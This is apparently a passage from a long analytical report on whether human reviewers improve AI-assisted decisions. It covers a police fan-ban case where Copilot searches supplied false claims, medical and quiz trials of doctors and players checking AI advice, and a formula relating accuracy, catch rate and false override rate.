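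The chief constable, Craig Guildford, twice gave Parliament a wrong explanation of where the West Ham match came from. On 1 December he said it came from "social media scraping" and denied that it came from an AI search. On 6 January he said that it came from a Google search and that the force did not use AI. Six days later he wrote to correct this. The Home Affairs Committee accepted that he had not meant to mislead it, because his staff had not told him about Copilot. But it criticised him for not finding out after members asked him directly. He retired that month, according to LBC's *Former West Midlands Police chief facing gross misconduct probe*.

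The AI errors came too late to start the police towards a ban, because the chair was already asking about their preference for one on 9 October. Cooke's main explanation is confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence that fits what one already believes. Having settled on an account, the force had little reason to question a search result that agreed with it. The table supports Cooke's explanation because, leaving aside the match, all seven errors made the disorder look worse or the Maccabi supporters more dangerous, whereas random mistakes would have fallen in both directions.

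The most serious distortion may have been one of emphasis, and people were responsible for it. The police knew of threats against the visiting supporters, but the Home Affairs Committee found that what they presented to the group focused heavily on the danger from those supporters. The police also failed to consult local Jewish representatives, who might have questioned this account, before recommending the ban. Checking every sentence of the report against the Dutch sources would have revealed the eight errors, but not the views of people who had not been consulted.

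AI still did some damage by supplying false claims that supported the case for a ban. The claims reached the group as statements by senior officers in a police document, on a matter in which the police were the experts, and this concealed where they came from. The Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC, 2026) is investigating Guildford, three officers and a staff member. The staff member is alleged to have taken inaccurate information from AI searches and done nothing to keep it out of briefings. The IOPC has not decided whether anyone has a case to answer.

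In March 2026 the force's officers still could not use Copilot, according to Police Oracle's *Police chief ‘absolutely determined’ to learn lessons from Maccabi away fans ban* (2026). The inspectorate's full report followed in September. It recommends that members of safety advisory groups declare any use of AI and that a person always verify its output, according to Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026). The declaration is the more important of the two measures. The use of Copilot in Birmingham appears to have been unauthorised, and two of the most senior officers did not at first know of it, so they could not have known which statements needed the extra check. A rule about AI also would not have covered the figure of 5,000 officers, which Guildford called a "professional assumption".

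### Doctors who read an AI report first

A hospital trial was more encouraging. After testing the chatbot PreA on simulated patients, Tao and colleagues tried it in early 2025 with 2,069 real patients and 111 specialists at two hospitals in western China. They randomly assigned patients to use the chatbot alone, use it with a staff member's help, or not use it. Patients who used it spent about three and a half minutes answering its questions on a phone. It then produced a report with their history, possible diagnoses and suggested tests, which the specialist read for about 15 seconds before the consultation. For the other patients, the specialist got a sheet with only their age and sex.

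A doctor with patients waiting might simply adopt the chatbot's diagnosis. To test for this, the researchers took 576 clinical notes about patients who had used the chatbot and 300 about patients who had not. They trained a classifier, a program that sorts items into groups, on two thirds of the notes, then used it to predict which group each remaining note came from. If doctors had been copying the chatbot's assessments, the notes about its users should have shared features that the other notes lacked.

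The classifier did no better than chance at identifying the chatbot users' notes. Its F1 score, which combines the share of those notes it found with the share of its picks that were correct, was 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1. Tossing a coin for each note would score about the same, given the mix of notes. The researchers also found no significant difference between the groups in the recorded histories and examinations, or in the numbers of diagnoses, tests and treatments. They call the result "compelling evidence" that doctors did not directly adopt what the chatbot wrote.

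The result is good evidence against wholesale copying. If doctors had habitually pasted in the chatbot's text or ordered every test it suggested, this would probably have shown up. But the researchers had made copying difficult by having doctors read the report on the patient's phone, so that they could not paste from it into their notes. The result may therefore reflect that precaution as much as the doctors' independence, and a hospital that puts the report straight into its records system should not count on the same outcome.

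The test could not show whether doctors followed the chatbot when it was wrong. Suppose its main diagnosis was wrong for 5% of patients and doctors accepted half of those errors, writing them up in their own words. That would affect about 14 of the 576 notes, and about five of the nearly 300 in the classifier's final test. No classifier would detect so few ordinary-looking notes. The comparison of diagnoses would not reveal them either, because it covered only the number of diagnoses a doctor recorded. To measure how often doctors catch the chatbot's errors, someone would have to establish the right diagnosis for each patient and look at the cases the chatbot got wrong.

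A separate analysis compared the chatbot's reports with doctors' notes on the same patients. The diagnoses agreed in 66.7% of cases, and disagreement on histories, diagnoses and tests ranged from 2.8% to 5.7%. Most of the remaining cases could not be compared because the doctor had left that part of the note blank. High agreement would be expected if the chatbot was usually right, but also if doctors deferred to it.

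The doctors had a safeguard that the Safety Advisory Group lacked, because the patient was in the room and could correct the report. They also had more information than the doctors who started with an age and a sex. Yet consultations were 28.7% shorter when patients had used the chatbot alone, averaging 3.14 minutes instead of 4.41. In a shorter consultation, the doctor has fewer chances to hear about a symptom that the chatbot did not ask about, and if the doctor does not ask either, the symptom will be missing from both the report and the notes.

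## When does a human check improve a decision?

A reviewer can improve on an AI system only by overriding it, and every override either corrects a mistake or creates one. For a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to pay a rent claim, three numbers determine which happens more often.

### The condition for a yes-or-no decision

Call the AI system's accuracy a, the reviewer's catch rate h, and the reviewer's false override rate f. The final decision can be right in two ways. Either the system was right and the reviewer left its recommendation alone, which happens in a share a(1 − f) of cases, or the system was wrong and the reviewer overrode it, which happens in a share (1 − a)h. With only two possible answers, rejecting the wrong one always gives the right one. So:

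final accuracy = a(1 − f) + (1 − a)h

The system alone would score a. Review adds (1 − a)h, the mistakes the reviewer corrects, and subtracts af, the correct recommendations the reviewer spoils. It beats the system alone only if the gain exceeds the loss, which rearranges to:

h/f > a/(1 − a)

The right-hand side is the odds that a recommendation is correct. If a system is right 95 times in 100, the odds are 19 to 1, so for every mistake the reviewer could correct, there are 19 correct recommendations he could wrongly override. The left-hand side, h/f, measures how well he tells wrong recommendations from correct ones. If h/f is 10, he is ten times as likely to override a wrong recommendation as a correct one. A reviewer who overrode at random would have h equal to f, and would do harm whenever the system was right more than half the time.

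Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, arrive at nearly the same condition. They call it "Human Correction", which requires that when the final decision follows the person against the AI, the AI is wrong more often than right. A benefits office can test this with fairly little work by re-examining only the claims on which the official overrode the system and checking whether more than half of the overrides were correct. The office doesn't need to know a, h or f for this, but it does need better evidence about those claims than the official had.

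### One reviewer in three situations

Suppose an official catches half of the wrong recommendations and overrides 5% of the correct ones. The table shows the results for 2,000 claims. In the last row, he catches only 10% of the wrong recommendations because he and the AI system rely on the same bad source.

| Situation | System right | Mistakes corrected | Correct recommendations spoiled | Right after review |
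|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good system (a = 0.95, h = 0.5, f = 0.05) | 1,900 | 50 of 100 | 95 | 1,855 (92.75%) |
| Worse system (a = 0.70, h = 0.5, f = 0.05) | 1,400 | 300 of 600 | 70 | 1,630 (81.5%) |
| Worse system, shared bad source (a = 0.70, h = 0.1, f = 0.05) | 1,400 | 60 of 600 | 70 | 1,390 (69.5%) |

The official's review lowers accuracy with the good system. His ratio of 10 would be respectable in most jobs, but he needs 19 to improve on this system. With the worse system he needs only 2.3, and his review raises accuracy by 11.5 percentage points. He would improve on any system that was right less than about 91% of the time.

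In the last row his ratio is 2, which is slightly too low, so his checks no longer improve the decisions. His skill may not have changed. Suppose the good system also made 100 of the 600 mistakes, and false figures in the wage database caused the other 500. He still catches 50 of the first 100, but only 10 of the other 500, perhaps because a few claimants enclosed payslips. In total, he catches 60 of the 600.

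A worse AI system makes more errors for reviewers to correct, but whatever made it worse may also keep reviewers from catching those errors. For example, an official can correct for an outdated income limit, but probably not for false wages reported by employers. An office that knows the system's accuracy has fallen to 70%, but not why, can't tell how much its reviewers will help.

Telling the official to be more suspicious may not help either. Suppose the instruction raises his catch rate to 60% and his false override rate to 10%. Accuracy becomes 81% with the worse system, half a point lower than before, and drops to 88.5% with the good one. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) similarly distinguishes losses from relying on an AI too much or too little from losses from failing to tell cases apart. More suspicion changes only how much the official relies on the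 system.

### High catch rates can still do harm

Campagner and colleagues analysed seven medical studies in which clinicians recorded a diagnosis, saw advice from a real or simulated AI system, and then made a final decision. The clinicians' final decisions were more accurate than the AI alone in only three studies. The share of AI mistakes that clinicians caught was not enough to predict which three. Radiologists reading knee scans caught 66% of their AI's mistakes but overrode 20% of its correct advice, and 77% of their final diagnoses were right, compared with 80% for the AI alone. Endoscopists examining bowel lesions caught only 42% of their AI's mistakes but overrode 5.5% of its correct advice, and 80% of their final diagnoses were right, compared with 73% for the AI alone.

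In all four failures, the AI was more accurate than the unaided clinicians. Campagner and colleagues suggest that a strong system can discourage people from correcting it, which they call a "dominance trap". But the radiologists corrected many of the AI's mistakes, and the paper's own counts point at least as much to clinicians rejecting correct advice. Clinicians in those four studies rejected between about 10% and 20% of the correct advice, mostly by sticking to a wrong first diagnosis, and a more accurate system gives people more correct advice to reject.

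A reviewer can also do a good deal of correcting for no net result. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022), the AI was right two thirds of the time, so participants needed a ratio of 2. They overrode 35.1% of the wrong recommendations and 18.4% of the correct ones, a ratio of 1.9, and finished with about the accuracy the AI would have had without them. (How often people catch mistakes in other settings is a question for the experiments on catch rates.)

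### Two checkers and one source

Adding a second reviewer reduces mistakes only if that reviewer catches some that the first one missed. Suppose two officials each miss 20% of the wrong recommendations. If their misses are independent, the second misses 20% of what the first let through, so only 4% get past both. If a shared source causes all their misses, they miss the same ones, and 20% still get through, as they would with one reviewer.

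In most pairs of decision-makers, the two people's or systems' misses are partly correlated. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) gives a formula for how often both are wrong together. If each misses 20% of mistakes, the share that both miss is 0.04 + 0.16ρ, where ρ is the correlation between their misses, from 0 if they are independent to 1 if they always coincide. At a correlation of 0.5, both miss 12% of the mistakes.

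Testing the officials one at a time would not show how many mistakes get past both. Suppose that 15 of every 100 wrong recommendations come from false wages in a database that both officials consult, so neither can catch them. Each official also misses five of the other 85, independently. Each therefore catches 80%, and the office might expect the second official to miss only 20% of the 20 mistakes that the first missed, or four. In fact, both will miss about 15. To find this out, the office would have to give both officials the same claims and count the mistakes that both missed.

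Engineers who estimate the risk of human error have dealt with linked failures for decades. *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park) describes an established method that grades the dependence between two successive human actions in five levels, from zero to complete, and adjusts the chance that the second fails accordingly. *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi, 2002) treats a person and a computer aid examining X-ray films for cancer as one system and analyses how far their failures coincide.

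People and AI systems can bring some independence to each other's work. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) compared them on test items about subjects such as deception and bias. Committees of people were right on 62.5% and the AI on 65.3%, but often on different items, and the correlation between their errors was 0.41. Anyone who always knew which of the two to believe would have scored over ten points more than either. No real reviewer has that knowledge, so the figure is a ceiling. (Whether a second AI system would add as much is a separate question.)

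Shared sources can also make people too confident. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI system each flag 70% of the patients who have it and 1% of those who don't. When only one of them examines a patient and flags the disease, the chance that the patient has it is 6.5%. If both flag it independently, the chance is 83.1%. But if the AI's flag only repeats the doctor's evidence, the chance is still 6.5%, and a doctor who takes the agreement as confirmation will treat a patient who is probably healthy.

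Amin and colleagues call this mistake correlation neglect, and work out when it makes AI assistance worse than no assistance. In their model, a person estimates a quantity by combining their own evidence with the AI's as if the two did not overlap. Even a weak AI helps if the person has less than half of the AI's evidence. If they have more than half, a weak AI does harm because the error from counting shared evidence twice outweighs the benefit of the new evidence, though a strong enough AI can still help. The condition on h/f cannot be used to detect the harm from a weak AI because it leaves out the person's unassisted baseline.

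### When one kind of mistake is worse

The formula counts every mistake equally. With the good system in the table, review lowered accuracy from 95% to 92.75%. Suppose the official reviews only recommended refusals, so that each override turns a refusal into a payment. He then pays 50 claimants whom the system would have wrongly refused and 95 who were not entitled to the money. The office should keep the review, even though it produces more mistakes, if a wrongful refusal does more than 1.9 times as much harm as a wrongful payment (95 divided by 50), which is easy to argue for tenants facing eviction.

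More generally, review is worth having, before counting the reviewer's time, if:

(1 − a)h × harm avoided per correction > af × harm done per spoiled recommendation

Under the same weights, a review can raise accuracy and still do more harm than good. Suppose the official with the worse system is a fraud investigator who reviews only recommended payments. His 300 corrections stop wrongful payments, and his 70 errors refuse people who should have been paid. The office should drop his review if a wrongful refusal is more than about 4.3 times as harmful as a wrongful payment.

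Someone has to decide how much weight to give each kind of error, and an office that judges its reviewers by overall accuracy has in effect weighted them equally. The weights can also determine whether the system should make a recommendation at all. The rule in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity* (2024) weights each kind of error separately and issues a recommendation only where people deciding unaided make so many mistakes that recommending the opposite can only help.

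### Where the formula is too simple

Many decisions have more than two possible answers. An official choosing among several benefit rates can reject a wrong rate and replace it with another wrong one. Suppose he still rejects half of the worse system's mistakes, but picks the right replacement only 60% of the time. Final accuracy is then 75.5%, compared with 81.5% for a yes-or-no decision. Extra options can also help. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) points out that a person working with an AI may settle on an answer that neither first proposed.

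Review can also improve decisions on difficult cases even when reviewing every case lowers overall accuracy. Suppose the good system's 2,000 claims include 1,600 routine ones, of which it gets 16 wrong, and 400 complicated ones, of which it gets 84 wrong. The official catches half the mistakes and overrides 5% of the correct recommendations in both groups. On the routine claims he corrects 8 mistakes and wrongly overrides 79 correct recommendations. On the complicated ones he corrects 42 and wrongly overrides 16. If he reviewed only the complicated claims, final accuracy would be 96.3% instead of 92.75%, and he would review a fifth as many claims. The office would need a way to recognise complicated claims in advance. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) describes earlier work that allows for such differences by summarising how the person,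 the algorithm and the two combined perform on each type of case.

The formula also treats a as known, but an office whose sources are getting worse has last year's figure at best. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, ask when a person who is unsure how good an AI is can still be certain of gaining from it. If the AI's errors tend to run in the opposite direction to the person's, and its predictions are at least somewhat informative, a cautious way of combining the two always helps. If the errors run in the same direction, a gain is guaranteed only when the person's own information is poor enough, and the AI's good enough, to compensate.

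Byun and Wilder compared forecasts by people with forecasts by OpenAI's GPT-5 models. The correlation between their errors was 0.22 for the results of social science experiments and 0.96 for a set of questions about future events. The second figure probably overstates how much people and models think alike, since a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction. Both correlations are still positive, which makes it harder for a human check to improve a decision.

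A reviewer's h and f can change with workload and with a. An official who sees six mistakes in every 20 claims may check more closely than one who sees only one, or he may lose trust in the system and reject more of its correct advice.

People may also improve if they learn how their decisions turned out. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-analysed 74 studies from an earlier review by Vaccaro's team, only ten of which gave participants such feedback. People working with AI did 0.12 standard deviations better than whichever of the two did better alone when they got feedback, and 0.17 worse when they did not. The evidence is tentative, because the uncertainty ranges for both estimates include zero and none of the studies varied feedback experimentally.

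A benefits official would struggle to get feedback of that quality. Claimants he wrongly refuses may appeal months later, but those he wrongly pays have little reason to complain. If the office grades his decisions against the wage database, he will learn to trust the database even when it is wrong.

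## How often do people catch an AI system's mistakes?

The rate varies widely between studies. In one experiment, radiologists who saw an AI's wrong suggestion before rating a mammogram rated it correctly between 20% and 46% of the time, depending on their experience. In another, quiz players who had already answered correctly switched to an AI's wrong answer less than 2% of the time. Much of the difference seems to come from what the reviewers knew before they saw the AI's answer, and some of it from what the researchers chose to count.

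### What the pooled experiments show

Most experiments report only how good the final decisions were. Vaccaro and colleagues pooled experiments for AutoAnalysis and found that people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.35). Hedges' g is a difference in standard deviations, with a small correction for studies that have few participants. It puts results on one scale even if one study measured accuracy and another measured time. If scores follow a bell curve, a g of 0.53 means that the average person with AI does better than about 70% of people working without it.

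The 171 results behind the shortfall come from only 54 experiments, and removing eight outliers shrinks the shortfall from −0.35 to −0.20. The results also vary widely. I², which estimates how much of that variation reflects real differences between studies rather than chance, is above 92% for both comparisons. An office therefore can't treat −0.35 as a forecast for its own reviewers, who may do much better or much worse.

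AutoAnalysis updates a review that the same team carried out by hand. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They found that combining people with AI gave a gain of 0.64 over people alone, but a shortfall of 0.23 against whichever of the two did better alone. The two reviews share hardly any studies, and most studies in the earlier one tested AI that classifies or predicts rather than AI that writes. Finding the same pattern in two nearly separate sets of studies is better evidence than either review alone.

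The 2024 review found that people and AI together did better than either alone when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). One of the pooled studies tested several tasks with the same screen layout, the same pool of participants and an AI that was right 73% of the time. On spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, four points below the AI alone. On identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, so they must have corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 mistakes in every 100 pictures.

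The AI was equally accurate on birds and hotel reviews, so the difference came from how well people corrected it. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI on it. This fits how review works, since reviewers improve results only if they can tell wrong outputs from right ones. It also implies that reviewers would help least where the AI outperforms an office's staff, which is where the office has most reason to buy it.

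### Wrong suggestions and missing ones

To measure how often people catch an AI system's mistakes, researchers have to know which outputs are wrong, and the simplest way is to plant the mistakes. Dratsch and colleagues did this with 27 radiologists in a 2023 experiment, which Sánchez (2026) reviews in *Augmentation or erosion?* along with later medical trials. Each mammogram came with a suggested BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious it looks. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product they were trying out, but no AI produced them. The suggestions were right for the first ten mammograms, to build the radiologists' trust, and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

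| Radiologists | Rated correctly after a right suggestion | Rated correctly after a wrong suggestion | Implied accuracy over the 40 mammograms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

Someone who accepted every suggestion would have been right in 28 of the 40 cases, or 70%. Only the very experienced radiologists did better, and only slightly. They caught at least 45.5% of the wrong suggestions, and perhaps a few more, since a radiologist could reject the suggested category and then choose another wrong one. All three experience groups rejected correct suggestions nearly a fifth of the time, so experience helped radiologists reject bad advice but not accept good advice.

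When an AI system misses something, the reviewer has no suggestion to dispute. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez also reviews, ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service examined 60 sets of images with and without AI prompts. On the cases that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they detected) was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. Because the same readers examined the images both ways, the drop shows that they missed cancers they could have found unaided. Its size is uncertain because the study had only ten readers and the researchers chose a set of cases with unusually many AI errors.

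Some of this deference may not be specific to AI. In another experiment, researchers gave physicians the same wrong advice and attributed it either to an AI system or to a human expert. The advice reduced the physicians' accuracy about equally in both cases. The official in the rent case might have refused the claim just as readily if a senior colleague had written the half-page summary.

### When a reviewer makes the same mistake as the AI

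A reviewer who gives the same wrong answer as the AI may have reached it independently. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) describes an experiment that allowed for this. Thirteen family doctors in Spain held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients whose illnesses were hard to diagnose. An AI assistant generated possible diagnoses during every consultation, but the doctors saw them in only a random selection of the consultations.

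When the assistant's leading suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave a matching diagnosis in 55.8% of consultations, and doctors who could not see it did so in 38.8%. The difference was 17 percentage points, and with so few consultations it could be due to chance. The 55.8% figure alone would overstate how often doctors adopted the AI's mistakes, because doctors often made the same mistakes without seeing its suggestion.

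The assistant also helped doctors, who had the right diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations with it and 62.3% without it. The benefit may be smaller in practice, because one of the researchers works for the company that makes the assistant and doctors in both groups could not use the reference sources they would have in a real clinic.

The same problem affects a widely reported result about chatbots. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of reasoning for oneself. They ran three experiments with 1,372 people, using puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, which invites quick wrong answers. In a typical puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs ten cents,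 but it costs five. Participants could consult a chatbot that had hidden instructions to answer some puzzles correctly and others incorrectly. In the first experiment, compared with having no chatbot, accuracy was 25 percentage points higher when the chatbot was right and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Using the chatbot made people more confident even when it had misled them.

According to The Next Web's *Wharton researchers coined ‘cognitive surrender’*, people accepted a chatbot's wrong answers 80% of the time. This figure presumably covers only the puzzles on which people chose to consult the chatbot. It cannot cover every puzzle with a faulty chatbot, because PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* puts accuracy with faulty advice at about 31%, so at most 69% of the answers could have copied the chatbot's mistake. Faulty advice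 lowered accuracy by 15 points to reach that 31%, which implies that people without a chatbot were right only about 46% of the time. Since many of the wrong answers would have been wrong anyway, the 15-point drop is a better measure of the harm than the 80%.

Other researchers count only the cases in which advice turned a right answer into a wrong one. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. After a two-week break, the experts repeated the task with an AI's estimate beside each image. The AI improved their performance overall, but wrong advice overturned a correct assessment about 7% of the time. Earlier studies in other medical fields had found rates between 6% and 11%.

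The 7% and 80% figures can't be compared directly because they have different denominators. Suppose an AI is wrong on 20 of 100 images, and an expert working alone was right on ten of those 20. If the AI's advice leads the expert to switch to the wrong answer on seven of the ten, it has overturned 7% of all the expert's assessments, but 70% of those it could have overturned.

Counting acceptances and rejections also misses people who move partway towards a wrong answer. An official who lowers a false income of £1,840 by £100 has not accepted the AI's figure, but his own is still nearly twice what the claimant earned. Rosbach and colleagues found that the AI's figure influenced experts' final estimates almost as much as their own first figure did, and that its influence grew under a time limit. The experts did not reverse correct assessments more often under the time limit, but when they did,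 their final estimates were further from the truth.

### Effort and attitude

A reviewer may also let a mistake through because correcting it takes work. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people in the United States to each check ten carbon dioxide figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables in company reports. They randomly varied whether the first three figures were right or wrong, whether anyone who flagged an error also had to correct it, and whether good work earned a bonus.

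People who had to correct the errors they flagged were less engaged and accepted more wrong figures. The bonus made no consistent difference. Offices often make disagreeing more work than agreeing in the same way. For example, an official may be able to accept a recommendation with one click but have to write a paragraph to override it. Officials will then probably override less often, including when the recommendation is wrong.

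Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than demographic characteristics did. Participants had answered six questions about AI and automation in a separate survey at least a week earlier. Those who were more sceptical detected more errors and were more accurate overall. They seem to have been better at telling right figures from wrong, and an office should not expect officials to gain that ability just from being told to be suspicious. Beck and colleagues could measure scepticism but not assign it, so the sceptics may also have been more careful or better at reading tables.

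Some knowledge of AI does not make a reviewer immune. Sánchez describes a randomised trial with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. One group could consult a language model's ordinary suggestions on six written cases, and the other got suggestions into which the researchers had put serious errors on three of the six. The physicians who received the errors reasoned less accurately. Since every participant had taken the course, the trial leaves open whether untrained physicians would have done worse still. (Training and other remedies are a subject of their own.)

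### Rejecting advice that was right

Reviewers can also lose the benefit of an accurate system by trusting their own judgment too much. In a trial by Goh and colleagues, which Sánchez considers the most rigorous on open-ended diagnosis, 50 physicians worked through complex written cases. All had their usual reference sources, and a randomly chosen group could also use GPT-4. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

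These physicians had access to better answers than their own but gained almost nothing from them. Goh's team suggested that some prompted the model badly and that others dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but the trial did not test either explanation. GPT-4 is now an old model, but its accuracy was not what limited the physicians' performance, so a more accurate one might not help them much.

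Sánchez contrasts this with AI that marks suspicious spots during a colonoscopy, which has clearly helped doctors in randomised trials. A doctor can check a marked spot by looking at it, but checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one, so a doctor who cannot work out the right diagnosis alone may also be unable to recognise it. He presents this as an interpretation that nobody has tested directly. It would explain why the official in the rent case can check a sum more easily than a judgment that a claimant is unreliable.

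### Quiz teams that beat their AI

The most favourable result comes from quiz tournaments. For *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) recruited 23 experienced players, who formed nine teams and picked two AI agents as teammates before each round. On the bonus questions, the players first agreed on an answer, then saw each agent's answer, confidence score and explanation before giving a final answer.

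The players' first answers were right 42.8% of the time. At least one of a team's two agents was right 77.6% of the time, which is the highest score possible from choosing only between the agents' answers. The teams' final answers were right 81.7% of the time. In 5.5% of cases, they found a right answer that neither they nor the agents had started with. They abandoned a right answer for an agent's wrong one only 1.7% of the time, and missed 3.9% of their chances to replace a wrong answer with an agent's right one.

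Whether players caught an agent's mistakes depended largely on what they already knew. On about half of the questions, they had no answer of their own or little confidence in the one they had. They then adopted an agent's answer 96.3% of the time, although it was wrong in about a quarter of these cases. Evidently, people who can't judge an answer don't reject it just because it came from an AI.

Players were also easier to mislead when an agent agreed with them. When one agent repeated a player's wrong answer and the other gave the right one, players failed to switch to the right answer 64.5% of the time. When both agents gave the same wrong answer, players who had started with the right answer abandoned it more than 10% of the time. Agreement between advisers can make an error more convincing, as with the doctor who counts one piece of evidence twice.

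In another part of the game, an agent could answer without asking, and its answers took effect before anyone could review them. The players could stop an agent only by muting it, so they were judging its general reliability and could not catch individual mistakes. Eight of the nine teams scored more points by muting agents than they would have by leaving them on. But they muted later than they should have 73% of the time, often after an agent had already lost them points.

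Several features of the tournament favoured the teams. The question writers had looked for questions on which people and AI would make up for each other's weaknesses. The players were enthusiasts who soon learned whether they had been right, and the share of their final answers that were wrong fell from 28% to 18% over successive rounds. Quiz players can also often recognise a half-remembered answer when they see it on the screen, whereas an official who reads that a claimant earned £1,840 has no memory of the figure to check it against.

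### Do the experiments exaggerate the problem?

Motivation may explain much of the disagreement between studies, according to Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*. Among the studies of AI assistance that they collected, nine found automation bias and four did not. Five of the nine had recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online jobs, and given them tasks in which they had no stake, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. Two had tested people with relevant expertise on tasks that were not part of their work. Where experts did their own real tasks, the evidence of automation bias was much weaker, and all four studies that found none were of this sort. (The breakdown of the nine adds up to ten, so they may have counted one study twice.)

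This is a fair warning against applying results from unmotivated participants to judges or doctors. But a comparison of 13 studies cannot separate the effect of motivation from the studies' other differences, and a small study of experts may find no bias because it has too few participants. If low motivation were the main cause, paying people to be accurate should remove most of the bias, but the bonus in the emissions experiment had no consistent effect. In their third experiment, Shaw and Nave paid people for each right answer and told them after each puzzle how they had done. Performance improved, but a faulty chatbot still reduced accuracy. Low motivation is also a less likely explanation for the mammogram results, because the readers were specialists doing a version of their own job.

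The pooled evidence does not settle whether people recruited from online job sites gain less from AI than other participants do. AutoAnalysis found that they did, which supports Ziadeh and Knoche, but the 2024 review found no significant difference by type of participant. Vaccaro and colleagues treat such comparisons as exploratory because studies that recruit online also tend to differ in other ways.

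Another objection is that Dratsch's radiologists saw wrong suggestions on 12 of 40 mammograms, which Sánchez says is far above the error rate of systems in clinical use. This certainly inflates the number of bad decisions. The very experienced radiologists misrated 54.5% of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. When 30% of suggestions are wrong, that amounts to about 16 such misratings per 100 mammograms. If only 3% were wrong and the radiologists still misrated 54.5% of those mammograms, there would be fewer than two.

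It is less clear that a high error rate makes people worse at catching each mistake. Someone who has just seen several has more reason to look out for the next one, so rare mistakes may be easier to miss. In Skitka's flight experiment, the aid was right on 88 of 100 events, and students still followed about two thirds of its wrong instructions. (Whether people notice when a system's reliability falls over time is a separate question.)

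Experiments with simulated advice can overstate both how often reviewers catch errors and how much harm bad advice does. Researchers may plant errors on easy cases, where a real system would rarely fail and reviewers can catch errors more readily. The harm looks too large because a reviewer who follows bad advice on an easy case would probably have been right alone. Real mistakes occur more often on cases that people also find hard. The Spanish doctors, for example, made many of the same errors as the assistant without having seen them. Vaccaro and colleagues excluded experiments that used simulated advice, so it cannot explain the shortfall in AutoAnalysis.

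A large trial with real patients offers a check on the laboratory results. In Sweden's breast-screening programme, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading of their mammograms or the standard procedure, in which two people read each one. Sánchez reports that the AI-supported readers found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the standard procedure, and did 44% less reading. If they had missed many more cancers because the AI had not flagged them, more women should have been diagnosed with cancer between screenings. The rate of such cancers was 1.55 per 1,000 with AI support and 1.76 without, a difference that may be due to chance but shows no sign of an increase.

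The readers in Sweden may still have missed some cancers because the AI missed them, as the readers in the eye-tracking study did. If so, the AI's extra detections more than made up for those misses. The trial compared whole procedures and did not measure how often readers corrected the AI, so a good result could come from vigilant readers or from a good system that needed little correcting. A hospital that changed its scanners or software would need to know which, because the AI might then miss more cancers that readers would have to find.

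## Do people notice when a system or its data gets worse?

Changes such as new scanners can make a good AI system less reliable, and most leave its screens and reports looking the same. A reviewer then has to notice the decline as well as catch individual mistakes. Experiments suggest that people are poor at noticing such a decline, even when it is steep or when they see how each case turned out.

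### How a reliable system gets worse

An AI system learns from past cases, and its maker usually measures the accuracy it advertises on similar ones. Data drift is a change over time in the cases the system receives. Suppose the benefits office's system learned from claimants with one employer and a monthly payslip, and then a delivery company opens a depot in the town. More claimants now have weekly earnings that vary, and the system may misjudge their monthly income.

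*DC-Check* (2022), a checklist for developers, calls this kind of drift covariate shift. The mix of cases changes, but the right answer for any given case does not. A new income limit instead changes some of the right answers while the claimants stay the same. *DC-Check* warns that a system can fail silently when its cases no longer match its training, giving wrong answers with too much confidence.

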